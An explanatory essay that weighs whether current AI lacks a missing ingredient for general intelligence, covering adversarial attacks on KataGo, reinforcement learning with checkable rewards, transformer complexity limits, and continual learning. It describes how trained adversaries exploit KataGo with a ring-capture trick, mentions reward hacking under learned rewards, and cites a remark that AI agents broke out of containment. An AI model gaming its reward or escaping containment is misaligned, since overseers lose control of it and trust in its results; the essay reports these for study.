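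The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This adversary won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo used no search. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy and trained a second adversary with about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's training used. The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With ten million simulations a move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, and often until the last move before it.

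The adversary loses to amateur Go players. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it to win, without a computer's help, more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

The contest was a little unfair to KataGo, because no human champion faces an opponent that has practised extensively against a frozen copy of them. But a person who lost a ring of stones this way would probably watch for the trick in the next game. KataGo's weights do not change between games, so it can keep losing in the same way until its developers retrain it.

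Retraining has not solved the problem either. KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to a small fraction of its practice games, and KataGo learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained a modified adversary that won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations a move. They also tried nine rounds of alternately training the attacker and the defender, but the last attacker still won 42 percent of games with the same number of simulations.

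KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from the type of network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches and so could be bad at judging large groups of stones. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a different type of network, but it lost 78 percent of games to an adapted adversary. They now suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against itself may not explore strategies that neither side would choose. Training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with its StarCraft program AlphaStar, might work better.

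All three defences made attacks take more resources, so enough training might eventually stop them. But *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among the known weaknesses of Go programs.

The experiments support the view that such programs do not understand their games as humans do. KataGo can beat any professional, yet it misjudges a pattern that a novice can learn to handle from a short explanation. These failures are not evidence that narrow systems are harmless. Wang and colleagues point out that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could be disastrous.

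### Practice with answers that a program can check

LLM developers have borrowed much of the method used to train game-playing networks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives two typical examples of such checks, running tests on code and comparing a mathematics answer with the correct one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs, facts in a database and wins in games.

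The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the checker marks them. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, and a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average mark is then 0.25. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each mark with this average, so the correct solutions are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. It rescales these differences and uses them to adjust the model's weights, making the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, every mark equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. The problems therefore must be neither too easy nor too hard, which was also true of the games in XLand.

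The quantity that training tries to increase is

v(x, y) − β × KL

where v(x, y) is the checker's mark for answer y to problem x. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model before this training, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The penalty helps to stop the model from losing its other abilities while it chases marks. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) notes that large-scale training of this kind leads models to write out longer chains of reasoning before they answer, and makes them much better at complex problems.

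As with AlphaZero, nobody has to demonstrate the solution, so a model can discover methods that no person has shown it. But an LLM starts from human writing, which makes it more like AlphaGo than AlphaZero. It also has no opponent that improves along with it, so somebody has to find or generate harder problems.

But LLMs have a breadth that AlphaZero never had. The same network that practises equations also writes letters and answers questions about history. One of Alexander's readers imagined a similar combination of winning and writing. LLMs have since achieved some of their most striking results in mathematics, where computers can check proofs.

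Most work has no answer key, so developers can train a second network to predict how people would rate, say, a business report, and use its predictions as the reward. But *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) warns that learned rewards are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. It also says that simple rules do not scale to complex tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that even code, which can be tested, may pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong.

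Long tasks are also difficult to learn from, because a single score at the end gives little information about which of a hundred steps were good. A model may even reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) describes recent attempts to reward the steps as well as the outcome, but finds that rewards for long sequences of reasoning and tool use are still inadequate.

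Much therefore depends on whether training on problems that can be checked automatically also improves work that can't be. *Tulu 3* reported early gains on specific tests, such as school mathematics, while performance on other tasks held steady. This shows that the training can avoid harming other skills, but it doesn't show that the benefits spread to them. If the benefits spread poorly, we would expect failures like those on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects need human judges, although these projects also differ from mathematics problems in many other ways.

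If the benefits spread, or if better judges of open-ended work solve the problem, developers may only need more of what they already have. Otherwise, a way to learn without a reliable score could be a missing ingredient.

### David Silver's bet

David Silver, who helped create AlphaZero and MuZero, wants to remove the human data. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that the company was worth $5 billion and hoped to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government fund that backs the company, describes the goal as agents that discover new knowledge for themselves.

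In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain why the investment firm Sequoia is also backing Ineffable Intelligence. They describe a "superlearner" with no pretraining and no human examples to imitate. It would learn everything from basic movement to science through the consequences of its own actions, "in a world built to teach it". So far this is only an ambition described by investors.

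AlphaZero is the best argument for the idea. It learned chess without studying human games, and within hours it was stronger than a program built on human chess knowledge. But chess has rules that define winning, while a world that teaches physics or language needs another way to measure the learner's success. XLand was an early attempt at such a world, and Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on its agents, is now one of Silver's co-founders. The agents learned to play many games, but only ones made from XLand's own objects and rules. KataGo's defeats are another reason for caution, because they show that a system that learns only from itself can miss things a human teacher would quickly point out.

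Silver's project is based on the view that today's LLMs depend too heavily on human data, which is a version of the missing-ingredient claim. But this is little reason to feel reassured that AGI is far off, because the proposed ingredient is a method that DeepMind showed in 2017 could work in board games.

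## What it would take to know that an ingredient is missing

David Silver is betting that today's LLMs lack something important, and he may be right. Step 3 of the argument needs more than a bet, though, because it says that we know something is missing. To know this about a particular ingredient, we would need good evidence for each part of the definition:

1. AGI requires the ingredient.
2. Current systems lack it.
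3. Extending current methods will not supply it.

People usually argue that something is missing by pointing to a task that an AI system has failed. The failure is evidence that the system lacks an ability, but it does not show that AGI requires that ability or that more training would fail to provide it. KataGo tends to lose large rings of stones, which is a real gap in its play, but we cannot tell from those losses whether a general intelligence must be free of such blind spots.

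Even showing that a model lacks an ability can be hard. In 2022, a sceptic asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to suppose that the moon is made of green cheese and that cows chew cud, and then asked whether it follows that the moon is made of green cheese. It does, but GPT-3 answered no, apparently because the moon is not really made of cheese. Someone else then wrote the question into an imaginary lesson between a logic professor and a student, put some easier examples first and asked for a step-by-step explanation. GPT-3 then answered correctly a little less than half the time. That is no better than guessing, so the sceptic may have found a real weakness. But the wording of the question clearly affected the answers, so one failure with one wording would have been weak evidence.

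### What a proof can show

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a method will never do a particular job. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) gives an example from the P versus NP problem, which asks roughly whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Theorists imagine giving every computer an "oracle", a device that instantly answers one kind of question. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so a proof technique that works the same way with every oracle cannot settle the original question.

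Evidence that rules out a whole family of methods is the best kind of evidence that existing methods will not be enough, but it does not rule out methods outside that family.

Something similar exists for LLMs. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network that processes all the words of its input at once, through a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) worked out what a transformer can compute if it has to answer in one pass, without writing anything down first. They compared it with a circuit made of threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and check whether that number is within a limit. If the limit is three and the inputs are 110011, the gate outputs 0, because four of the inputs are 1, which is over the limit.

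For some problems, such circuits can handle longer inputs by adding gates that work side by side, without lengthening the longest chain of gates from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits like this can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a one-pass transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. Their main assumption is that each number inside the network has at most a few times log n bits of precision for an input of n words.

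This appears to rule out some ordinary problems. One is deciding whether a long list of statements, such as "if A and B are true, so is C" and "D and E are not both true", can all be true at once. A computer can solve this in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the list's length, which puts the problem in the class called P. It is also one of the hardest problems in P, since a computer can efficiently translate any other problem in P into a list of this kind. If a one-pass transformer could solve this problem for lists of any length, TC⁰ would contain all of P, and most computer scientists believe that it does not. If they are right, no amount of training would be enough, because no choice of weights would let the transformer solve the problem. Adding layers would not help either, because the number of layers would still be fixed while the lists can grow.

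Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that any network as easy to run in parallel as a transformer would have similar limits. Developers depend on this parallelism to train very large models, so the limits might be a built-in weakness of scaling.

The result confirms the objection a reader made to Alexander in 2021, that a network's sequence of calculations is fixed. The reader's evidence, that the language models of the day struggled with five-digit sums, was weaker. Shallow threshold circuits can add numbers of any length, so the models must have struggled for some other reason.

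The theorem covers only exact solutions to sufficiently large problems, so a transformer might still solve small ones easily. More importantly, the theorem does not apply to a transformer that can read its own output.

### How writing things down removes the limit

Imagine five cups in a row with a ball under one of them, and a long list of instructions such as "swap cups 2 and 5". Most people would find where the ball ends up by following it one swap at a time. A one-pass transformer cannot reliably find the ball for lists of every length, again on a standard assumption. But if it can write down the ball's position after each swap, it only has to work out the next position each time.

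LLMs usually work in this way on hard problems. They write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, and each new step becomes part of the input for the next. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that what a transformer can solve depends on how many steps it may write:

| Steps for an input of length n | If n is 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
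|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | Little more than with no steps |
| About n | About 1,000 | The cups problem, and any other that needs only a fixed number of states |
| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Every problem in P, and no others |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one step for each step the machine takes. The proof assumes a slightly idealized transformer and shows only that suitable weights exist. Training might not find them. The transformer can also need far too many steps to run in practice, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. Still, later work points in the same direction. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result in which writing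 out steps lets a transformer with few layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need many layers, even with less precise numbers than the earlier proof uses.

Merrill and Sabharwal found a gap that no amount of training could close, but developers can close much of it by letting the same network write intermediate steps. Researchers were already doing this in 2021, before the first proof appeared. A person who had read only that proof might have concluded that AGI needed a new kind of network, mistaking a limit on one way of using transformers for a limit on everything developers could do with them.

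These limits also depend on unproved assumptions about which classes of problems are different, and those assumptions could be wrong. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026 that one of their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that many claims about which problems are too hard to solve quickly rest on this hypothesis, although disproving it would not show that P equals NP. Merrill and Sabharwal's results do not rely on the hypothesis, so disproving it would not affect them.

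AI has also proved that some limits are real. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes an OpenAI proof that no method can multiply large N-by-N tables of numbers in fewer than about N^2.25 steps. He had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving that P and NP are different. The assumptions behind the transformer results could one day be proved too, but the results would still apply only to transformers that answer in one pass.

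### Comparing machines with brains

Without a proof, people often look to the brain for evidence. In *Bridging the Gap*, Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025) list seven capacities that they think AI systems lack and scaling alone cannot supply, and match each one to a feature of biology. For example, circuits in the front of the human brain assess how confident to be in a decision, and the brain reorganizes stored memories when it recalls them. Transformers have neither, and their weights stay fixed after training.

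These are real differences in mechanism, but different mechanisms can produce the same ability. A pocket calculator multiplies without a child's memory of times tables. Similarly, an AI agent can correct a file of notes where a brain would alter connections between cells. The notes may be a poor substitute, but finding out requires comparing what the agent and a person can do. Amiri Golilarz and colleagues offer a conceptual argument but no such comparison.

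A comparison with the brain would be stronger if it showed that nothing else could do the same job. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) tries to meet this standard. Humans are the only general intelligence available for study, so Bakshi wants to separate what any general intelligence must have from what humans merely happen to have. A proposed requirement passes only if a system without it could not acquire skills across some substantial range of tasks, and if at least two independent fields of study support it. Bakshi began with thirty candidates and merged those that overlapped, which left twenty-three, and on this account there is no single missing ingredient.

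The question is the right one, but Bakshi's evidence doesn't fully answer it. One requirement is "symbol grounding", meaning that a system's symbols must connect to things in the world. Bakshi supports it with evidence from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. For instance, people build concepts from bodily experience, and a witness in court must be able to refer to real events. Three of these four fields study human beings, so they may agree because they study the same species. Bakshi also makes five predictions and says what would prove each one wrong, which few people who say that something is missing do.

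### Four lists of missing abilities

If the missing ingredient were well known, people who looked for it independently should come up with similar lists. One list, posted on an online forum, names six research problems that must be solved to reach AGI. One of them is hierarchical planning, or handling tasks within tasks. For example, making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen.

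*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) names six areas in which human thinking shapes behavior but leaves few traces in the text and images used to train AI. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) surveys a large body of research and identifies fifteen gaps. The table groups the items on these three lists and the seven capacities from *Bridging the Gap*.

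| Ability | Forum list | Amiri Golilarz and colleagues | Mineault and colleagues | Akinrele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning after release | Continual learning | Adaptive learning rules | Lifelong learning | Continual learning; policy adaptation |
| Knowing how the world works | Learning from video | Embodied feedback | Social and common-sense reasoning | World modelling; feedback from the environment |
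| Monitoring its own thinking | – | Self-monitoring; metacognitive awareness | Metacognition | Metacognitive monitoring; detecting uncertainty; declining to answer |
| Planning | Hierarchical planning | – | – | Planning and adaptation |
| Choosing and keeping goals | – | Goal restructuring; initiative | – | Goal formulation; goal persistence |
| Revising what it knows | – | Representation repair | – | State revision; safe knowledge updates |
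| Other | Data efficiency; generalization; reliability | – | Cognitive flexibility; abductive reasoning; emotional intelligence | Persistent memory; hidden state; tool use |

Learning after release is the only ingredient clearly on all four lists. Knowing how the world works is also on all four if the category is broad enough to cover learning from video, moving a body and guessing what other people think, but these may be quite different problems. Self-monitoring is on three lists, and everything else is on one or two.

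Even this overstates the agreement, because the lists from Amiri Golilarz and colleagues and from Akinrele and colleagues share three authors. Choosing goals and revising knowledge appear only on those two lists, so their support comes from one research group. The support for planning looks more independent, since it appears on both the forum list and the one from Akinrele and colleagues.

The lists also differ on why the abilities are missing. Amiri Golilarz and colleagues blame the structure of current systems, while Mineault and colleagues blame the training data. Mineault's group wants to keep transformers and current learning methods but train the models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, brain recordings and transcripts of people talking through a problem. They suggest first collecting about 500 hours of data to test this. If it works, the abilities on their list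 will be real gaps but not missing ingredients, because current methods will have supplied them.

Akinrele and colleagues describe the gaps more cautiously. For nearly every item, they cite methods that already help, such as external memory or checks on a model's reasoning, and explain why the results are still fragile. The difference between a fragile ability and an absent one matters here because more of the same work might improve a fragile ability, while an absent one may need something new.

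Evidence about what current systems can do is also patchier than the lists suggest. Mineault and colleagues looked at 37 benchmarks that leading companies had used to present three models in late 2025, and found very little testing of the abilities on their own list, with the clear exception of a version of Chollet's ARC puzzles. They also asked the models for a web app with three chess positions that each allowed checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but most often used impossible positions. Even with repeated feedback, the coding agent Claude Code didn't check the positions with a chess library that the app had already loaded. Mineault and colleagues offer this as an example of poor self-monitoring, though they expected that later models might fix this particular fault.

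Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, said in 2025 that he thought something was missing but did not know what. He had often named memory, continuous learning, judgment and insight, but each was debatable. ChatGPT, for example, already had a kind of memory. He compared the situation to watching computer-graphics films at an annual conference. Each year's images looked real to him until he saw the next year's and noticed what had been missing, such as hair that moved properly.

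Newman's position is reasonable. AI systems still fail at many things, and people shouldn't need a complete diagnosis to believe that something is missing. But if we cannot say what the ingredient is, we cannot check whether AGI needs it or whether current methods could supply it. Surveys of researchers on whether scaling will be enough have the same limitation, because they collect opinions about an ingredient that may have no agreed name.

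### What happened to earlier claims

People have claimed for decades that AI is missing an ingredient, and some of their claims were specific enough to check. Chess is the oldest well-known example. Many people saw it as the height of human reasoning and expected a champion program to need something like human thought. They were right that chess programs lacked general intelligence, but Deep Blue's victory showed that a program could play great chess without it.

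Winograd schemas were a more careful test. They are pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the schemas in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, because answering correctly seemed to require knowledge of the world. By about 2020, the best language models were getting around 90 percent of the original set right.

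Some people missed the change. The sceptic who tested GPT-3 on logic also complained that no language model could reliably interpret "it" in two sentences about a dog chasing a cat. But when someone else gave GPT-3 each sentence five times, all ten answers were correct. This doesn't settle whether GPT-3 had common sense, because the test may have been easier to pass without it than Levesque had hoped.

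The same sceptic thought that neural networks could not manage tasks that need planning, such as writing long programs, and there was a plausible mathematical reason to agree. If a system gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, it would finish only 37 percent of hundred-step tasks. But if the error rate falls to 0.1 percent, it finishes 90 percent of them. Mineault and colleagues report that the best models have gone from completing half of the tasks that take people 4 minutes (GPT-4) to half of those that take 16 hours (Anthropic's Mythos), a 240-fold increase in task length. They attribute this increase mainly to fewer errors per step.

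People's success rate still falls more slowly than models' as tasks get longer, perhaps because people notice mistakes and change course. In the data that Mineault and colleagues use, people completed 90-minute tasks about half the time and 16-hour tasks about 20 percent of the time. On their curve for recent models, a model that completed 90-minute tasks half the time would complete only about 3 percent of 16-hour tasks. The shape of the models' curve has hardly changed since GPT-4. So the sceptic was wrong about long programs, but may have been right that people have a way of handling long tasks that the models lack.

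In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo observed that chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding had all once seemed to be grand challenges for AI, and that systems far less general than people expected had solved each of them. He thought the pattern would continue through mathematics, programming and many office jobs.

His observation is a reason to doubt both that a particular task will require a missing ingredient and that a system must be general because it has done something astonishing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was arguing with Ngo at the time and is much more worried about catastrophe, said he could accept a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis before AI became an existential danger. He considered designing certain kinds of molecular machinery a different order of problem. Anyone who agreed with him then has no reason to treat November's proof as the arrival of AGI.

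Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, is impatient with people who keep changing the test. He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved famous mathematical problems. Now that both have happened, he says, some people claim they never doubted it and name a new test. He has a point, but changing a test is not always dishonest. After Deep Blue, it was sensible to conclude that chess had been a bad test of general intelligence. A new test is more convincing if people commit to it in advance, as Bakshi does, and say what they will conclude if a machine passes.

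An ingredient could still be missing despite this history, because a list of claims that turned out to be wrong leaves out those that haven't been disproved. Some past progress did need new ideas, such as the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Without it, more text and bigger computers might not have produced today's LLMs.

Mathematics has a recent example of a new idea that mattered. The problem is to find the fewest colors needed to color every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to prove that at least five are needed. OpenAI's system later raised that minimum to six with an entirely different approach. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed when he heard the news that the system had found a bigger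 network. He concluded that searching had reached its limits and that the problem needed a new idea, which the AI system found.

### Self-awareness and true understanding

Some of the proposed ingredients are harder to test for than the ability to play chess or write long programs. One is self-awareness, which, according to one of Alexander's readers, algorithms could never have. Another is true understanding, which some people say LLMs lack however well they perform.

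In 1980, the philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument about understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches the characters by shape to entries in the rulebook, copies out the characters the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The replies are so good that everyone outside thinks there is a Chinese speaker in the room, but the person doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because a computer does nothing that the person in the room doesn't do.

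Some critics replied that the person is only part of a larger system, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. Other critics suggested putting the program in a robot, so that its words would be connected to things it could see and touch. Searle thought the robot's cameras would only supply more symbols. Others replied that we judge whether people understand us by how they behave, and should judge machines the same way. Searle said he was asking what understanding is, not how we recognize it.

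Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle's argument succeeds. For the question of what AI can do, though, the important part is his starting assumption that the room answers as well as a native speaker. If he is right, a system without understanding can still hold any conversation that a person could. That would make understanding a poor candidate for a missing ingredient, at least where AGI means the ability to do certain tasks. We might learn a good deal about minds from Searle's argument, but it gives no reason to expect a machine without understanding to fail.

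The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point in 1984, when he compared asking whether machines can think with asking whether submarines can swim. A submarine crosses the ocean whether or not we call that swimming. As Bakshi notes, Alan Turing had already set aside the question about machines in 1950 because he considered it too vague to settle. He proposed asking instead whether a machine's performance could pass for a person's.

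Aaronson (2026) makes the same point as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models from 2021, implying that they only stitch together scraps of text. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so its correctness does not depend on whether the models that helped write it understood mathematics.

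Dijkstra's comparison is less helpful when "understanding" means something people can test. A tourist who has memorized a phrasebook and a fluent speaker can both order coffee, but only the fluent speaker can cope if the waiter says the machine is broken. Similarly, people who say LLMs lack understanding may mean that the models will fail in unfamiliar situations, which is a prediction about behavior. Understanding in this sense is a candidate ingredient like the others, and showing that it is missing also requires evidence that AGI needs it and that current methods cannot provide it.

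A defender of Searle could also argue that people need conscious understanding to handle unfamiliar situations, so no machine without it could answer as well as a native speaker. That may be true, but it gives up the assumption that the room's replies are perfect, and the argument would then depend on showing that machines do fail.

Self-awareness also has two meanings. One is having experiences, which may matter greatly for how people ought to treat a machine, but nobody has a behavioral test for it. The other is keeping track of what one knows and noticing one's own mistakes, which researchers can measure. Akinrele and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a question can change how confident a model appears without changing how often it is right. For emotional intelligence, Mineault and colleagues similarly leave aside whether machines feel anything and propose testing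 whether AI systems can recognize people's emotions and respond to them well.

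## Learning quickly and continuing to learn

Learning after release, which all four lists of missing abilities include, is probably the strongest candidate for a missing ingredient. Researchers call it continual learning, which means gaining lasting skills and knowledge while in use, without losing old ones. People often confuse it with sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. A learner could have either ability without the other, for example by picking up a skill quickly and forgetting it by the next day.

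### Why models do not remember

LLMs learn during a conversation, in a sense. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, a good model can play it a few messages later. Its weights have not changed, but the software feeds it the whole conversation, including the rules, each time it writes a reply. Researchers call this in-context learning, where the context is the text the model is reading. In a new conversation, the rules are gone unless the software saved a note and adds it to the new context.

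Developers could keep training a model's weights on what users tell it, but this often goes wrong. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) explains that new data tends to have either too much effect on a trained network or too little. Developers with a lot of new data therefore usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for an LLM.

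When new data has too much effect, it causes catastrophic forgetting, in which learning one task ruins a network's performance on earlier ones. Suppose a tiny network predicts how many minutes late a bus will be. It has one weight for rain and one for rush hour, and adds the weights for whichever conditions apply. It trains first on rainy rush hours, when the bus is 20 minutes late, and then on rainy days outside rush hour, when the bus is on time.

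| Training so far | Rain weight | Rush-hour weight | Prediction for a rainy rush hour (should be 20) | Prediction for rain alone (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First task | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| First task, then second | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both tasks, alternating | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Training on the second task corrects only the rain weight, but the first task also depends on that weight, so the network now gets rainy rush hours wrong. One pair of weights solves both tasks, and the network learns it if it keeps training on both.

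Rehearsing old material also helps real language models. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model's retention of its first task after five later updates was 19.3 percent without rehearsal and 84.8 percent with it. But when the model learned 3,000 facts in stages, it could recall only 31 percent of them even with rehearsal, compared with 61.2 percent when it trained on all of them at once.

### Losing the ability to learn

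A network can also have the opposite problem and gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity. Using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair, and so on for 2,000 pairs. The later pairs were no harder than the early ones, but accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early pair to 77 percent on the last, according to *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of their paper. That is about as accurate as a network with no hidden layers.

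They found the same pattern in other experiments. One network learned to recognize five kinds of object, then ten, and eventually a hundred. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower. A simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning did well until the friction of the floor changed, and adapted worse after each further change. Even when the friction stayed the same, the ant's performance collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps.

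During this long training, many of a network's units had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become near copies of each other. The remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on. (Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how to adjust each weight.) The program keeps a running score u for every unit and updates it at each step:

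u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Units that contribute little for a long time end up with low scores. Every so often, the program takes the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change does not disturb what the network already does. It then protects the new unit from replacement for a while to give it time to become useful. In the experiment with a hundred kinds of object, the program replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates.

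This small change eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment and let the network keep learning through the long series of ImageNet pairs. Together with a mild penalty on large weights, it also kept the ant improving. But these networks were small, and Dohare and colleagues did not try the method on LLMs because a systematic study would have needed too many training runs at millions of dollars each. The method also addresses only the loss of plasticity, not forgetting. In the experiment with a hundred kinds of object, the network kept practising the old kinds, so we can learn little about forgetting from that result.

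Loss of plasticity may matter less for LLMs. Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, points out that developers already train LLMs in several stages on very different data, which could not work if each stage badly damaged what the model had already learned or its ability to learn more. He cites evidence that larger networks forget less, especially after broad early training. Lampinen thinks the real gap is cumulative learning, where he considers language models still weakest. For example, a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better because of it.

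### The case that imitation is not enough

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) makes the most careful argument that LLMs lack something needed to keep learning. He starts with systems that clearly keep learning, such as AlphaZero and the human brain. Each permanently changes its connections as it gains experience, so new ideas can build on earlier ones, and each can discover things nobody showed it.

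Byrnes then imagines training a transformer to imitate a program that is learning to play the Atari game Breakout. The training data covers a million steps, during which the program goes from random to expert play, and then the transformer's weights are frozen. The transformer might copy the program's moves quite well. But the program got better by changing its weights a million times, and Byrnes does not believe that a transformer with fixed weights could reproduce that process and keep improving beyond what was in its training data. He argues that the only practical way to find out where a million steps of learning lead is to run the learning algorithm.

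Byrnes thinks LLMs have the same limit because they begin by imitating human writing. An LLM can imitate Joe before and after he spends a month studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but it cannot imitate the process that changed him, at least not well enough to use it in a field that does not exist yet.

Byrnes thinks a longer context would not help. He imagines an LLM trained on data with no linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and then given a shelf of linear algebra textbooks in its context. A person given the same books would find the first chapter baffling, but after a few weeks the same sentences would make sense. The LLM would have to make sense of the books again for each word it writes, using the same weights and number of layers. He predicts that it would fail on any question that required building on the books.

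One commenter replied that the LLM could write itself a simple explanation of a matrix, then use it to understand the next idea. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing explanations that helped. Byrnes answered that such notes only add to the textbook, and that no textbook could explain the advanced ideas in one reading to a model that had never seen the basic ones.

Byrnes accepts that a transformer can in principle get around its fixed number of layers by writing things down, as Merrill and Sabharwal proved, but does not accept that an LLM would come to understand a subject that way. The linear algebra experiment could settle this, but nobody had run it when Byrnes wrote. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* describes a somewhat similar test from Tencent and Fudan University, with 1,899 tasks based on material such as fictional legal systems and invented game rules. Even a perfect score might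 not persuade Byrnes, because a fictional legal system is still made of familiar things like courts and contracts.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, goes further, saying in the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning" because all learning is continual. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience rather than from people. They argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learned beforehand is only an approximation that it must keep correcting. For example, an agent can't learn in advance how one particular office files its invoices, however much it is trained. That is a good reason to think an agent must adapt, but it doesn't show that its weights must change, because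 the agent could write the filing rules down instead.

### Notes, long contexts and retraining

Whether notes are enough is something researchers can measure. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave AI agents long series of related tasks. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, and scores better the fewer times it has to look something up. An agent that remembers how the database works should get faster. Halfway through, the database is reorganized, so some of what the agent learned is now wrong. The researchers compared each system with a copy that started every task afresh:

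gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 percent. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the context, gained 25.4 percent across six series. The same model gained only 18.2 percent when it kept a notepad instead, and a more elaborate memory system built on GPT-5.4 gained 8.6 percent at about twice the cost. Agents often held on to early conclusions after feedback showed that those conclusions were wrong.

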